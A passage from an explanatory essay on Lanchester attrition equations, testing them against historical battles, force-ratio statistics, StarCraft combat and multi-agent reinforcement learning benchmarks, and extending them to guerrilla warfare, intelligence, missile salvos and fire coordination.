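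Lucas and John Dinges then counted only the troops fighting each day at Kursk. R² rose to 0.62 for the linear law, 0.54 for the logarithmic law and 0.29 for the square law. When they divided the battle into four phases, such as the German attack on prepared defences and the later withdrawal, R² reached about 0.8 for all three laws. But a model that ignored numbers and predicted the average loss for each phase did just as well, so what the armies were doing mattered far more than the daily changes in their size.

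A Lanchester model with enough parameters can fit a battle perfectly without explaining it. *Modeling Competitive Dynamics with Heterogeneous Lanchester Equations* (Das, 2019) models tank losses at Kursk from the numbers of tanks and guns. Earlier methods, with one set of parameters for the whole battle, gave an R² between 0.22 and 0.48. A separate set for each of 14 days gave an R² of 1, but by Das's count this model has 102 parameters, fitted to only 28 daily losses. Das reports that it also predicted omitted days slightly better than a five-phase model. It is hard to see how, since a model with separate parameters for each day has none for an omitted day.

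The war in Ukraine is a difficult test case for a reason similar to the one at Iwo Jima. Both governments keep most of their own losses secret, so anyone fitting these equations has to rely heavily on estimates.

### The logarithmic law

Under the logarithmic law, each side loses a constant percentage of its own force per day, however large the enemy is:

dA/dt = −bA and dB/dt = −aB.

Richard Peterson applied the logarithmic law to tank combat in 1967. The law might also describe losses from disease, or from bombardment so heavy that everyone in the area is equally at risk. Army planners assume something similar when they estimate casualties as a fixed number per thousand soldiers per day.

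The attrition order is 0, so adding units increases a side's own casualties but not the casualties it inflicts. If A's 100 units are 10% more effective than B's 300, B loses a larger percentage of its force each day. If both sides give up after losing the same percentage, A wins, and it would also win if B had three million units. The law therefore can't hold over a wide range of force ratios, though it might be a fair approximation when the sides are of similar size.

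Herbert Weiss found evidence from the American Civil War that the effect of numbers on casualties changed with the size of the battle. In small battles, according to Johnson, a larger force tended to suffer relatively fewer casualties, as the square law predicts. In battles with more than 15,000 troops on both sides, a side's losses rose with its own numbers and did not depend on the enemy's. Weiss suggested that a growing force becomes an easier target while its ability to bring more weapons to bear tapers off, much as crowding limits fighting animals.

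Pincombe and colleagues found the same pattern at Kursk. Soviet losses tended to be higher relative to German losses on days when the Soviets had a greater numerical advantage, whereas the square law predicts that they should be lower. The correlation between the ratio of losses and the ratio of forces was 0.70.

The operations researcher L. R. Speight had already proposed a different explanation for such results. Commanders send more troops where they expect more resistance, so large commitments are a result of heavy fighting as well as a cause of it. Pincombe and colleagues replied that this effect could make data appear to fit the logarithmic law only if the real process were a mixture of the linear and square laws. I think that reply is too strong, because if a commander sends more troops on days when he expects heavy losses, his losses will rise and fall with his own numbers under any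 law.

Their most useful finding is that the tonnage of small-arms ammunition the Germans used each day, multiplied by the number of Soviet troops, had a correlation of 0.89 with Soviet losses. The linear law predicts this if ammunition measures the amount of fire. But from the fourth day onwards, the tonnage had no relation to the number of German troops, so the number of soldiers was a poor measure of fire.

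### Comparing hundreds of battles

Most historical records give only each side's starting strength and total losses. Analysts have therefore compared many battles by plotting the casualties a side inflicted for each one it suffered against the ratio of its numbers to the enemy's, using logarithmic scales for both. If effectiveness does not vary with the force ratio and losses are moderate, the slope is approximately the attrition order minus 1.

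Helmbold (1995), in *Personnel Attrition Rates in Historical Land Combat Operations*, reviewed these studies. The table adds Johnson's results for training exercises.

| Records | Slope |
|---|---|
| Prediction of the square law | +1 |
| Prediction of the linear law | 0 |
| Prediction of the logarithmic law | −1 |
| 939 battles, 1618–1905, excluding sieges | −0.35 to −0.55 |
| 149 sieges, 1618–1905 | −0.27 to −0.87 |
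| About 860 battles from several collections | −0.31 |
| 60 engagements in Italy, 1943–44 | −0.41 to −0.59 |
| 18 days of the Battle of Britain | −0.54 |
| 315 air fights in the Korean War | +0.43 |
| 157 US Army training exercises | −0.91 |

The first two sets of battles come from a 1962 study by Daniel Willard. For the larger collections, Helmbold puts the usual slope between −0.3 and −0.5. At those slopes, doubling a side's relative numbers reduces the ratio of casualties it inflicts to casualties it suffers by 19% to 29%. Under the square law, the same change would double that ratio. Osipov's much smaller set of 38 battles had suggested a positive slope of about 0.5.

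Individual battles vary widely around these averages. Fain (1977), in *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare*, analysed the 60 engagements in Italy and found a correlation of only −0.26 between force ratios and casualty ratios, so force ratios accounted for about 7% of the variation.

It is tempting to conclude that the true attrition order is between 0.5 and 0.7. Helmbold calls this kind of inference the "Constant Fallacy", because it assumes that the rates in the equations are the same in every battle. If outnumbered sides that fight tend to be more effective, the slope mixes the attrition order with that tendency. Suppose A's relative effectiveness is typically (B/A)^c. Then

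slope = n − 1 − c,

where n is the attrition order. A slope of −0.4 fits an order of 0.6 with no such tendency. It also fits the linear law if a side outnumbered two to one is typically 1.3 times as effective, and the square law if it is typically 2.6 times as effective.

In the extreme case, commanders fight only when the two sides are evenly matched. Then c equals n and the slope is −1 whichever law holds, so the records would seem to follow the logarithmic law perfectly even if every battle followed the square law.

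The way historians compile the figures can have a similar effect. Helmbold quotes a research team that could not find the strength of German divisions at Anzio, so it multiplied their known infantry by five, then added 25% to both strength and casualties. This kind of adjustment makes losses rise with a side's own numbers. Casualty totals also usually include prisoners, many of whom surrender after one side has lost, and Lanchester's equations don't cover surrender.

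### How well numbers predict victory

Helmbold compared winners and losers in three overlapping collections of land battles and one of naval battles, the largest with more than a thousand entries. In all four, winners were on average about as numerous as losers. Smaller forces must therefore have won often, and Helmbold concluded that strength had little association with victory. Losers typically suffered at least twice as many casualties as winners, but this does not help predict the winner beforehand.

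Fain also found force ratios to be poor predictors, both in Italy and in Willard's older battles. The US Army's planning manual still lists minimum ratios, including three attackers for each defender of a prepared position. In *An Examination of Force Ratios*, Christian (2019) argues that history does not support such rules and that planners should not rely on them.

Adding troops could still help despite these results, because recorded battles are a selected sample. A commander who is badly outnumbered and has no other advantage usually tries to retreat, wait or surrender, so no battle is recorded. The outnumbered sides that do fight are more likely to have good ground, surprise or better troops. Helmbold found that attackers had only slightly greater numbers than defenders and generally suffered no more casualties, which he took as evidence against an inherent advantage in defence. This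 finding probably reflects the same kind of selection, since attackers choose where and when to attack and can avoid the strongest positions.

Selection also affects estimates of decisiveness, the exponent m in the ratio form. Hwang fitted contest success functions to battles from seventeenth-century Europe and the Second World War, and such fits are hard to interpret without a separate measure of effectiveness. If the exponent also applies to effectiveness, A's odds of winning are

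(aA / bB)^m.

Suppose again that A's relative effectiveness is typically (B/A)^c. The odds become (A/B)^(m(1 − c)), so an estimate based only on numbers will give m(1 − c) instead of m. If a side outnumbered two to one is typically 1.74 times as effective, c is 0.8, and a true decisiveness of 5 will be estimated as 1. If it is typically twice as effective, numbers will appear to make no difference.

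### Disputes and wars between states

Political scientists have tested a version of the ratio form on whole countries. Their standard measure, the capability ratio, is one state's share of the two states' combined capabilities, based on population, industry and military resources. Treating that share as the state's chance of winning gives the ratio form with m = 1. Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, found that the capability ratio predicted the outcomes of militarised disputes barely better than guessing. They used machine learning to build another measure from the same data, and it did about ten times better.

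The data on national resources contained useful information that the simple ratio missed. The new measure could still often be wrong, because an improvement ten times as large as a very small one may still be modest. Disputes also include threats and border incidents, in which states use only a fraction of their resources.

Capabilities seem to matter more in full-scale wars. In *Wallets, Ballots, or Bullets*, Henderson and Bayer (2018) found that states with greater military capabilities were more likely to win their wars, whether or not they were richer or more democratic than their opponents. In a war, a state has more time to turn its population and industry into military forces, so national totals are a better guide to what it eventually commits.

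The political scientist Stephen Biddle argues that how an army uses its forces matters more than how many it has. Troops who spread out, take cover and move while others keep the enemy under fire can survive weapons that would destroy a larger force advancing in the open. In *Democracy and Military Effectiveness*, Biddle and Long attribute most of democracies' apparent advantage in war to superior human capital, good relations between soldiers and civilian leaders, and Western cultural background. These traits can be at least partly measured before a battle, so skill does not have to be inferred entirely from who won.

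The Dupuy Institute reports Biddle's view that neither Lanchester's theory nor the three-to-one rule has empirical proof, and that predictions based on how armies use their forces, as in his own approach, also have a "poor" record.

### Effectiveness inferred from the result

Analysts can make almost any battle fit these models by adjusting the soldiers' effectiveness after the result is known. If a small army wins, they can say each of its soldiers was worth several of the enemy's, but this only restates the result unless they have other evidence of the soldiers' quality.

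To try to include quality in her study of Italy, Fain replaced the force ratio with military analysts' scores for weapons, terrain, weather and defensive position, and sometimes morale, training and leadership. The slope changed from −0.59 to +0.47, so the stronger side by this measure inflicted relatively more casualties. The scores accounted for only about 9% of the variation. The analysts who judged morale and leadership could also have known how the battles ended.

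She also cites a study of the Korean War that calculated casualties to within 1% to 13%. This accuracy is limited evidence for the model, because the method of setting the killing rates forced the model to match the beginning and end of each battle. A fairer test would estimate the rates from some battles and use them to predict others between the same forces.

Training exercises avoid some of these problems, because the organisers choose the forces and electronic equipment records the hits. Johnson used 157 exercises at the US Army's National Training Center, where visiting units fight a resident opposing force. Force ratios accounted for 48% of the variation in casualty ratios, far more than in Italy, but the slope of −0.91 was close to the value predicted by the logarithmic law. Johnson thought the square law failed mainly because troops under fire stop shooting or moving, so a side's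 effectiveness changes during the fight.

A simpler explanation may be that most exercises continue until both sides have lost a large share of their vehicles, in which case total losses would rise with starting numbers under any law. The times of the hits could help distinguish the two explanations. Under the square law, a side's losses per minute should fall as the enemy loses vehicles, whereas under the logarithmic law they should depend only on how many vehicles that side has left.

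## Combat in strategy games and multi-agent reinforcement learning

Analysts of historical battles usually have to guess how effective each side's soldiers were. The video game StarCraft, in which players gather resources, build armies and command them against each other in real time, removes much of that guesswork. Players know every unit's hit points (the damage it can take) and how fast it deals damage, so researchers can calculate effectiveness before a fight instead of inferring it from the result. They also have recordings of thousands of games. Because a script, a trained network or a person can command the same units, researchers can vary the quality of control and hold everything else fixed.

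### Fitting an attrition order to simulated fights

Stanescu and colleagues adapted the general Lanchester law to StarCraft in 2015, when the best programs still lost to good human players. They wanted a program to be able to choose between attacking and retreating without simulating each possible fight, which is slow.

They began with mixed armies. Each unit gets an effectiveness equal to its damage per frame (the game's unit of time) multiplied by its hit points. The program averages this over the whole army and calculates

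fighting strength = average effectiveness × (number of units)ⁿ.

With n = 2, this is the rule MacKay recommends for mixed forces.

Injured units are harder to model because they shoot as fast as healthy ones. Suppose one healthy marine (a basic rifleman) fights two marines with half their health left. By the time the healthy marine has killed one opponent, the two have dealt enough damage to kill it, so one injured marine survives. The linear law, which adds up damage times health, wrongly predicts a draw. Stanescu and colleagues instead count an injured unit's effectiveness in proportion to its remaining health. With n = 1.56, the two injured marines have a strength of 0.5 × 2^1.56, or 1.47, against 1 for the healthy one. The formula then predicts that 0.97 of an injured marine survives, very close to the actual result of one.

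The order of 1.56, which worked best on average in their simulated fights, is a compromise between units that can shoot from where they stand and units that must walk to each new target. They did not report how much accuracy fell at other orders. An order of 1.56 may be too high for hand-to-hand fights in the real game. Uriarte and Ontañón (2016) point out in *Combat Models for RTS Games* that the simulator, SparCraft, does not model collisions between units. Simulated units therefore never block each other's way, so the fights leave out the kind of crowding that probably lowered the order in the Age of Empires experiment.

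Stanescu and colleagues tested the formula on 500 simulated fights between armies drawn from seven types of unit, with the same simple script controlling both sides. With effectiveness values fitted to 10 other fights, the formula correctly predicted 89.8% of winners, and with 500 training fights it predicted 93.2%. The accuracy of an earlier model, in which ten marines counted for exactly ten times as much as one, rose from 83.0% to 91.2% on a somewhat easier set of fights. The new formula needed little training because the game's statistics were a good starting point.

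They then put the formula into UAlbertaBot, a program that builds only zealots, a type of swordsman, and attacks whenever it predicts a win. It played 200 games against each of six other programs:

| Method of predicting fights | Games won |
|---|---|
| Simulation | 60.8% |
| Formula with the game's statistics | 63.9% |
| Formula with values learned for each opponent | 69.7% |

Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between the first two rows about one time in twelve. The evidence that learned values helped is stronger, but 70% of the improvement came from games against one opponent, MooseBot, against which the win rate rose from 69% to 93%. The program gained little against IceBot, which keeps its infantry in bunkers, where an attacker can't count them.

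Learned effectiveness values could in principle measure skill, because a player who handles marines well gets a higher value for the same marines. Stanescu and colleagues did not report the values, so we cannot tell from the tournament how much players differed.

### Professional games and the fights left out

Uriarte and Ontañón tested several models on fights between human players. They extracted every fight from 600 recordings of professional games. Their final sample contained 6,066 fights, and the average fight involved 9.4 units across both sides and lasted about seven seconds.

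| Rule for naming the winner | Correct |
|---|---|
| Square law | 94.1% |
| Each army's firepower stays constant throughout | 93.6% |
| Sum of damage rate × square root of hit points | 92.1% |
| Sum of damage rate × hit points | 90.4% |

The last rule is equivalent to the linear law, so the square law correctly predicted about 225 more winners than the linear law. Some of that lead may be because the square-law model also accounted for which units could shoot at aircraft. Uriarte and Ontañón did not test an order of 1.56.

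The second rule describes combat incorrectly, because an army that loses units also loses firepower. It predicts winners nearly as well as the square law because, when the units within each side are identical, both rules predict a win for the side with the larger product of total damage rate and total hit points. Predicting winners therefore tests how numbers and quality combine, but barely tests whether losses follow Lanchester's equations during the fight.

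The sample also leaves out nearly all the fights. Uriarte and Ontañón give a total of 140,797, although their counts by type of ending add up to 152,525. On either total, about two thirds ended because reinforcements arrived, and more than a quarter because nobody attacked for six seconds, often after a withdrawal. Only about 8% ended because an army was destroyed. Removing fights with mines, and fights in which one army never hit back, left about 4% of all the fights.

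Players can retreat from a fight they expect to lose, or send help to one that looks close. Fights to the death are therefore likely to include many one-sided encounters, in which almost any sensible rule predicts the winner. Evenly matched fights are harder to predict. In *A Dataset for StarCraft AI & an Example of Armies Clustering*, Synnaeve and Bessière (2012) found that simply comparing army values in professional games predicted only 61.7% of winners when the larger army was worth at most 10% more than the smaller, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

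Estimating an army's chance of winning accurately is harder than predicting which army is more likely to win. *Approximation Models of Combat in StarCraft 2* (2014) compared its estimates with the results of repeated test fights. In one match-up, an army with an estimated 88% chance of winning won half the fights, and in another, an army with an estimated 19% chance won 90% of them.

Even perfect accuracy on professional games would reveal little about the value of skill. If good control makes both players' units 40% more effective, the two gains cancel, and a formula that ignores the players will still predict the right winner. A player with a 10% edge would change the result only when the armies were close in strength.

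Two other results from Uriarte and Ontañón bear more directly on how well players control their units. On the 4,558 fights that SparCraft could handle, its detailed simulations predicted at most 88% of winners, while the square law predicted 94.5%. They suspect that the simulator's scripts control units differently from human players. They also estimated from the recordings how much damage each type of unit actually did when professionals controlled it, but using those estimates reduced the square law's accuracy to 90.7%. Their method divided the damage behind each kill equally among all the enemy units that could have caused it, which was probably too crude to show who had used their units well.

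### From formulas to learned predictors

Researchers now mostly train neural networks to evaluate a position or predict what happens next, but the networks have not always beaten older methods. *Three-dimensional attention Transformer for state evaluation in real-time strategy games* (2025) compared three networks that evaluate the state of a game, and in one comparison two of them did no better than traditional models.

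*World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents StarWM, a language model trained on about 50,000 examples from the game. Given what a player can see and plans to do, StarWM predicts what the player will see five seconds later. Unlike Lanchester's equations, it has to work with incomplete information, because the game hides enemies that are out of sight.

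StarWM predicted the player's own economy well but was only slightly useful for combat. Its average error for enemy units' health was 7.9 percentage points, against 9.2 for assuming that nothing would change. It did worse than that assumption for enemy units' positions. A program that used StarWM to check its plans won 15 to 30 percentage points more games against the built-in opponents. Most of that gain could have come from better planning of resources and production, where StarWM's predictions had improved the most.

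### Trained teams that fight outnumbered

The best evidence on control comes from fights between identical units in which one side has fewer. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) sets up 14 small fights in StarCraft II to test multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs learn by trial and error to earn a shared reward. Each program controls one unit and sees only what is near that unit. The team earns reward for damage, kills and victory, and loses if time runs out.

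When a trained team breaks even against more units of the same type, we can use the attrition order to calculate how much more effective its control has made each unit. For 5 marines against 6, the gain is (6/5)², or 1.44, under the square law, and (6/5)^1.56, or 1.33, at the order that Stanescu and colleagues found. The table compares these gains with three sets of win rates. The script makes the whole team attack the nearest enemy until that enemy dies. QMIX was the best learning method in the 2019 tests. The MAPPO results come from *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021).

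| Fight | Gain needed to break even, square law | Gain needed, order 1.56 | Script | QMIX, 2019 | MAPPO, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 marines against 6 | 1.44 | 1.33 | 0% | 70% | 89% |
| 10 marines against 11 | 1.21 | 1.16 | 12% | 97% | 97% |
| 27 marines against 30 | 1.23 | 1.18 | 0% | 49% | 94% |
| 6 zealots against 24 zerglings | 16 | 8.7 | 0% | 1% | 100% |

QMIX won almost exactly half its fights with 27 marines against 30, so the gain from its control was about 1.2. Where a team wins more than half its fights, the gain is larger than the figure in the table, but we can't tell by how much. The units start in the same places every time, so luck plays a small part, and a slight improvement in control could turn an even contest into a near-certain win.

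The zealots' figures reflect unit strength and terrain as well as control. A zealot is much stronger than a zergling, a small, fast animal that bites. The narrow passage where they fight also lowers the attrition order. If the zealots could turn the fight entirely into duels, they would need four times the zerglings' effectiveness to break even, instead of nine or sixteen times.

Control has improved the marines' effectiveness by a factor of at least 1.2 to 1.4. This is more than side A's 10% edge, but far less than the factor of 5.6 to 9 that A needs against an opponent with three times its numbers.

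Newer methods have raised some of these win rates further. *MAGIC* (2026) reports 95.6% for 5 marines against 6 and 83.4% for the zealots. But comparisons between papers are unreliable. MAPPO won only 54.8% of the zealot fights in *MAGIC*'s tests, although it had won all of them in the 2021 results. Yu and colleagues got 84% from QMIX in the fight where it had won 1% two years earlier. Differences in tuning and training length can therefore matter as much as the choice of method.

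### How control makes units more effective

A unit keeps shooting at full speed until it dies, so killing one enemy does more good than wounding two. Suppose that n units all shoot at one enemy at a time, while their M opponents spread their fire so evenly that none of the n dies before the end. Adding up the damage that the opponents deal before they die, the n units absorb

M(M + 1) / 2n

units' worth of health. Five marines facing six would absorb 4.2 marines' worth. They have five, so they would win without losing anybody. Against seven opponents they would have to absorb 5.6, and would lose. In large forces, the side that focuses its fire can beat up to about 1.4 times its own numbers, which is the same as doubling its effectiveness under the square law.

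Real opponents don't spread their fire so evenly, but a team can make them do so. If an injured marine steps back, the enemy has to shoot at a healthy one, and the injured marine survives and keeps shooting. *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that its teams learned to focus their fire and withdraw injured units, and sometimes sacrificed a unit to mislead the enemy.

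Focusing fire can also waste shots. If eight hits kill a marine and 27 others fire at it at once, 19 shots are wasted. Some of the team must also walk to get within range. This may explain why the script, which always sends the whole team after one enemy, lost every fight of 5 against 6 and 27 against 30.

Units that shoot can retreat while they reload, then turn to fire, and so avoid most damage from units that must come close to attack. Players call this kiting. In one of the 14 fights, three stalkers, which shoot, face five zealots, which fight up close and are especially effective against stalkers. The script never won this fight, but MAPPO won essentially every time by having the stalkers lead the zealots around the map. An enemy that is chasing and can't strike kills at a rate close to zero, so no fixed value of effectiveness describes the fight well. The stalkers keep their advantage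 only as long as the zealots follow them.

The zealots learn to stand in a line at the narrow passage. The zerglings then crowd in front of the line, and few of them can attack at once.

### Why the wins overstate the gain

The enemy units in these fights are under almost no control. Samvelyan and colleagues set the game's built-in AI to "very difficult", but Michalski, Christianos and Albrecht (2023) suspected in *SMAClite* that the setting made no difference. They ran three of the fights at different difficulty levels, using the same random numbers each time, and the enemy units behaved identically. They still did when the AI player was removed. The units follow a single order given at the start, to advance to a set point and attack anything on the way. The trained teams' gain therefore comes from using good control against almost none, and a good player should gain less against another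 good player.

The teams also practise the same fight repeatedly. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained teams whose members could see only a clock and their own identity number. These teams still won often in many of the fights, including 27 marines against 30, by repeating a memorised sequence of moves. They could not learn to win with 5 marines against 6, or with the zealots at the passage, so winning those two fights does require units to react to what happens.

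Skills learned in this way can be very specific to the opponent. Michalski and colleagues built a simplified copy of the game, in which trained zealots got a full score of about 20 at the passage. Without retraining, the same team scored 4.5 in the original game, where the zerglings are better at surrounding a line.

Ellis and colleagues' version of the test changes the units and their starting positions in every fight. Trained teams won only about half their fights against equal numbers, which suggests that their control was little more effective than the enemy's single order. With 20 units against 23, they won very rarely. To break even, they would need a gain of 1.32 under the square law, or 1.24 with an exponent of 1.56. Both are smaller than the gains 5 marines need against 6.

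*MAGIC* has since raised the win rate for one kind of 5-against-5 fight to 66.5%, compared with 47.5% for MAPPO in the same tests. A 66.5% win rate means odds of about 2 to 1, an advantage that would offset about 15% more opponents if decisiveness in these fights is 5, and about 7% more if it is 10. *MASTARS* (2026) found that teams trained with QMIX still fell short of near-expert win rates on the randomised fights.

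Other researchers have made the opponent harder to predict. In SMAC-Hard, a test described in *MARPO* (2025), the enemy switches at random between several scripts. *SLICR* (2026) adds trained enemy teams and tests the learners on opponents they have not met before. *Value-based CTDE Methods in Symmetric Two-team Markov Game* (2022) trained both teams at the same time, but only with equal numbers. To measure how far skill can make up for numbers, researchers would need to match well-trained teams against less well-trained ones at several size ratios and find the ratio at which each pair is evenly matched.

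The original fights may understate what control can achieve, because each unit acts on its own limited view. A single commander who sees everything could coordinate better, but a shared view is not enough by itself. In *JEV-Star*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let a model called JEV choose each unit's actions from a shared view of the fight, following a plan written by GPT-6 Astra. Neither model was trained specifically for the game. Over 105 fights on SMAC-Hard maps, the pair killed 38% of the enemy on average but won only 7 fights. In fights of 3 marines against 3, the pair killed two thirds of the enemy but never won. JEV chose each unit's target separately, and nothing stopped several units from wasting shots on the same enemy.

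The same pair of models won both of its full games against the strongest built-in opponent that doesn't cheat. In a full game, a player can make up for clumsy fighting by building a larger army. The models expanded their economy early and first attacked after more than seven minutes, which suggests that they won more by numbers and planning than by control of individual units.

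## Information and coordination in extended combat models

The square law assumes that units never waste shots on each other's targets, whereas JEV's units do. It also assumes that every unit can find a live enemy and knows at once when it has killed that enemy. In models without these assumptions, an outnumbered side can gain far more from hiding or firing first than from slightly better weapons.

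### Fighting an enemy who is hard to see

In the ambush model from Deitchman's *A Lanchester Model of Guerrilla Warfare* (1962), if A is hidden and aims its fire while B is visible and fires blindly,

dB/dt = −aA and dA/dt = −cAB,

where c is the rate at which each of B's units kills any one hidden unit. Dividing the second equation by the first gives a dA = cB dB, so

aA − cB²/2 = constant.

The two sides are evenly matched when aA = cB²/2, where A is the size of the hidden force and B the size of the visible one. B is squared, as under the square law, but A is not, because blind fire hits more units when more are hiding in the same area. Doubling the hidden force therefore lets it hold off only 1.41 times as many opponents.

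Suppose A's 100 units hide among 1,000 possible positions. B's 300 units spread their fire evenly over all of them, including positions that are empty or hold only casualties, so c is b/1,000. With its usual 10% edge in skill, A destroys all 300 of B's units and has 59 left. In the open, A would lose all 100 of its units and destroy 19 of B's. A would need about 409 hiding positions for an even fight, or 450 without the edge in skill.

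Deitchman concluded that guerrillas on the attack could beat a larger, better-armed regular force. The regulars could win by choosing suitable weapons, tactics and group sizes, but he thought it would be extremely hard to reduce the high ratios of regulars to guerrillas that successful defences had needed.

Group size matters because the model squares only the visible side's numbers. If B's 300 units arrive in three columns of 100, A loses about 14 units in all instead of 41. A can also attack each column with part of its force without losing more, because a smaller ambush takes longer but gives the column fewer targets. These results depend on A's units staying hidden while they fire, but a muzzle flash or a missile launch can give away a position.

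Atkinson, Kress and MacKay (2021), in *Targeting, Deployment, and Loss-Tolerance in Lanchester Engagements*, interpret the same equations differently. In their version, the visible side knows all the enemy's original positions but can't tell which units are already dead. Each extra enemy unit then adds a position and spreads the visible side's fire more thinly. If A0 and B0 are the starting numbers, c becomes b/A0 and the break-even condition becomes

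aA0² = bB0²/2.

This is the square law again with B's effectiveness halved, which raises A's break-even ratio from 1.05 to 1.48. Decoys and cover reduce B's effectiveness further, in proportion. If only one apparent position in ten ever held a real unit, B's effectiveness falls to a twentieth of its original value, as in the example with 1,000 positions.

If neither side can tell live targets from dead ones, the two handicaps cancel and the break-even ratio returns to 1.05. B still beats A in the open, but it loses 37 units instead of 19, because it keeps shooting at positions where A's units have already died.

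Poor targeting on both sides can also reduce other advantages. In one of Atkinson and colleagues' examples, one side can initially deploy a quarter of its force and the other can deploy half. With perfect targeting, this difference shifts the break-even point as much as cutting the more restricted side's effectiveness to 58% of normal. When neither side can tell live units from dead ones, the difference is equivalent to a cut to 82%.

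### How much intelligence is enough

Kaplan, Kress and Szechtman (2009), in *Confronting Entrenched Insurgents*, found very few models that dealt with the role of intelligence in combat, and none for guerrilla warfare. In 2014, Kress and MacKay published one in which a fraction δ of the visible side's fire goes to live enemies and the rest goes to positions at random. Atkinson and colleagues use a version in which all the positions held real units at the start:

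dA/dt = −bB × [δ + (1 − δ)A/A0].

When δ is 1, this is ordinary aimed fire. When δ is 0, it is Deitchman's model. In between, B's effectiveness at the break-even point is multiplied by

(1 − δ) / (2 × [1 + δ ln(δ)/(1 − δ)]),

which rises from 0.5 to 1 as δ goes from 0 to 1. The table also applies the model to A's units when they hide among ten times as many positions. In both cases, A has its 10% edge.

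| Share of B's fire aimed at live units | A's break-even ratio, positions known | A's break-even ratio, ten positions per unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.48 | 4.7 |
| 5% | 1.40 | 3.2 |
| 10% | 1.35 | 2.6 |
| 25% | 1.26 | 1.9 |
| 50% | 1.16 | 1.4 |
| 100% | 1.05 | 1.05 |

When force A is well hidden from force B, B's first few reliable sightings help it the most. B's effectiveness triples when the share of its fire aimed at live units rises from 0 to 10%. A can hold off three times its numbers only while that share is below about 6%.

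More information always helps in this model, but other improvements can become more valuable. When the positions are known, Atkinson and colleagues calculate that 1% more troops help B more than one extra percentage point of aimed fire once δ is above 0.03, and a 1% higher killing rate does once δ is above 0.15. When the enemy has ten positions per unit, these thresholds rise to about 0.43 and 0.93. An army that already knows where its enemies are should buy more troops or better weapons much sooner than one searching for a hidden force.

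These figures assume that wasted shots are harmless. In a separate model by Kress and Roberto Szechtman, misdirected fire kills civilians, and their deaths bring the insurgents new recruits. Suppose 100 insurgents live among 1,000 people, every shot kills somebody, and each civilian death produces one recruit. The insurgency then shrinks only if more than 44% of the fire is aimed. Below that level, sending more soldiers makes the insurgency grow faster. *The planar Lanchester model of insurgent warfare* (2025) studies models of this kind with more complicated collateral-damage functions.

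Guerrilla models have little support. Schaffer (1968) added morale and supporting weapons to the equations but described his models as "not adequate to predict the outcome of an insurgency". He thought they could help check whether casualty claims were credible.

*Lanchester Theory and the Fate of Armed Revolts* (Atkinson, Gutfraind and Kress, 2011) applied another descendant of Deitchman's model to revolts then under way. In this model, each side fights better where the local population supports it, and the forces' starting sizes do not affect the final result. If 40% of the population supports the rebels, the rebels win outright only if the regime retakes its own regions less than two-thirds as effectively as the rebels seize them.

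They had no reliable data for estimating effectiveness or testing the model. In June 2011, they thought a long stalemate was the most likely result in Libya unless foreign help went into attacking the regime's own areas. The rebels took Tripoli that August. The model isn't necessarily wrong, since it allowed for a victory if foreign support changed, but because effectiveness was unmeasured, it could fit almost any outcome.

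### Missile salvos and finding the enemy first

Lanchester's equations describe a steady exchange of fire. Wayne Hughes of the US Naval Postgraduate School published a model in 1995 for warships, which fire missiles in large groups and can shoot some of the incoming ones down. In one exchange,

A's losses = (accurate missiles fired by B − missiles intercepted by A) / hits needed to disable one of A's ships.

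The losses can't be less than zero or more than the whole fleet. B's losses follow the same formula with the sides reversed.

Suppose A has three ships and B has nine. Each ship fires six accurate missiles, can intercept one, and is disabled by one hit. If A finds B first, it fires 18 missiles. B intercepts nine, and the other nine disable all of B's ships before they can fire. If B finds A first, A loses all three ships without firing. If both fire at once, both fleets are disabled. In this example, the outcome depends only on who fires first, and a side outnumbered three to one can win without losing a ship.

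But if each ship can intercept two missiles, B stops all 18 and A's surprise attack does no damage. Finding the enemy first is decisive only when one salvo can overwhelm the enemy's defences.

When both sides fire at once, the number of ships matters most. Doubling one side's ships has exactly the same effect on the percentage each side loses as doubling the firepower, interceptions and durability of every ship on that side. Suppose 10 ships meet 12 identical ones. Each ship fires three accurate missiles, intercepts two, and is put out of action by two hits. The smaller fleet loses eight ships, or 80%, and the larger loses three, or 25%.

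For the smaller fleet to inflict the same percentage loss as it suffers, each of its ships would need (12/10)² = 1.44 times the firepower of a ship in the larger fleet. The square law gives the same requirement whenever the two sides' ships are equally durable and intercept equally many missiles, as long as neither fleet is wiped out. A 10% advantage in firepower therefore offsets about 5% more ships, even with missile defences. Defences mainly make the result more lopsided when the sides are unequal, because a small numerical advantage can greatly increase the number of missiles that get through.

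Analysts have applied the model to the 1942 carrier battle of the Coral Sea, counting bombers as missiles and fighters as interceptors, and to the Iron Dome defence system in 2012. Like Engel's fit to Iwo Jima, these reconstructions don't test the model's forecasts if the analysts estimate accuracy and interceptions from the same engagements.

### Shots at the same target

Coordination affects how many accurate shots are wasted on enemies that other units also hit. Gaver's *Models That Reflect the Value of Information* studies coordinated fire in a single volley and then in a Lanchester model. Suppose 100 units each fire once at 100 enemies, and every shot kills its target. If each unit takes a different target, all 100 enemies die. If each unit picks its target at random, some enemies are hit several times and others are left untouched, so only about 63 die.

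The waste from uncoordinated fire hardly depends on the size of the forces, but depends much more on how lethal each shot is. If every shot kills its target, ten uncoordinated units firing once each at ten enemies kill 65% of them on average, and 1,000 firing at 1,000 kill 63%. If each shot has a 10% chance of killing, 100 uncoordinated units kill about 9.5 of 100 enemies, compared with 10 when they coordinate.

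The waste also grows with the number of shooters per target. If every shot in the first volley kills and each unit picks its target at random, B's 300 units destroy about 95 of A's 100, while A's 100 destroy about 85 of B's. B has three times as many units but kills only 12% more. B still wins, because it has about 215 units left and A has about five. The square law avoids this problem by assuming that kills happen one at a time and that everyone immediately sees the result.

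When every unit in a force fires at the same enemy, as in the StarCraft script that sent 27 marines after one opponent, a larger force wastes more fire, because each volley kills at most one enemy however many units shoot. If both sides fight this way, their losses don't depend on their numbers, and the battle follows the linear law.

Coordinating fire has a large effect when only one side does it. If B's 300 units all choose the same target in each volley while A's 100 divide the targets perfectly, A destroys B in four volleys and loses four units. Armies seldom coordinate this well or this badly, so the example gives an upper limit on the benefit of coordination rather than an estimate of it.

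### Decision cycles and networks

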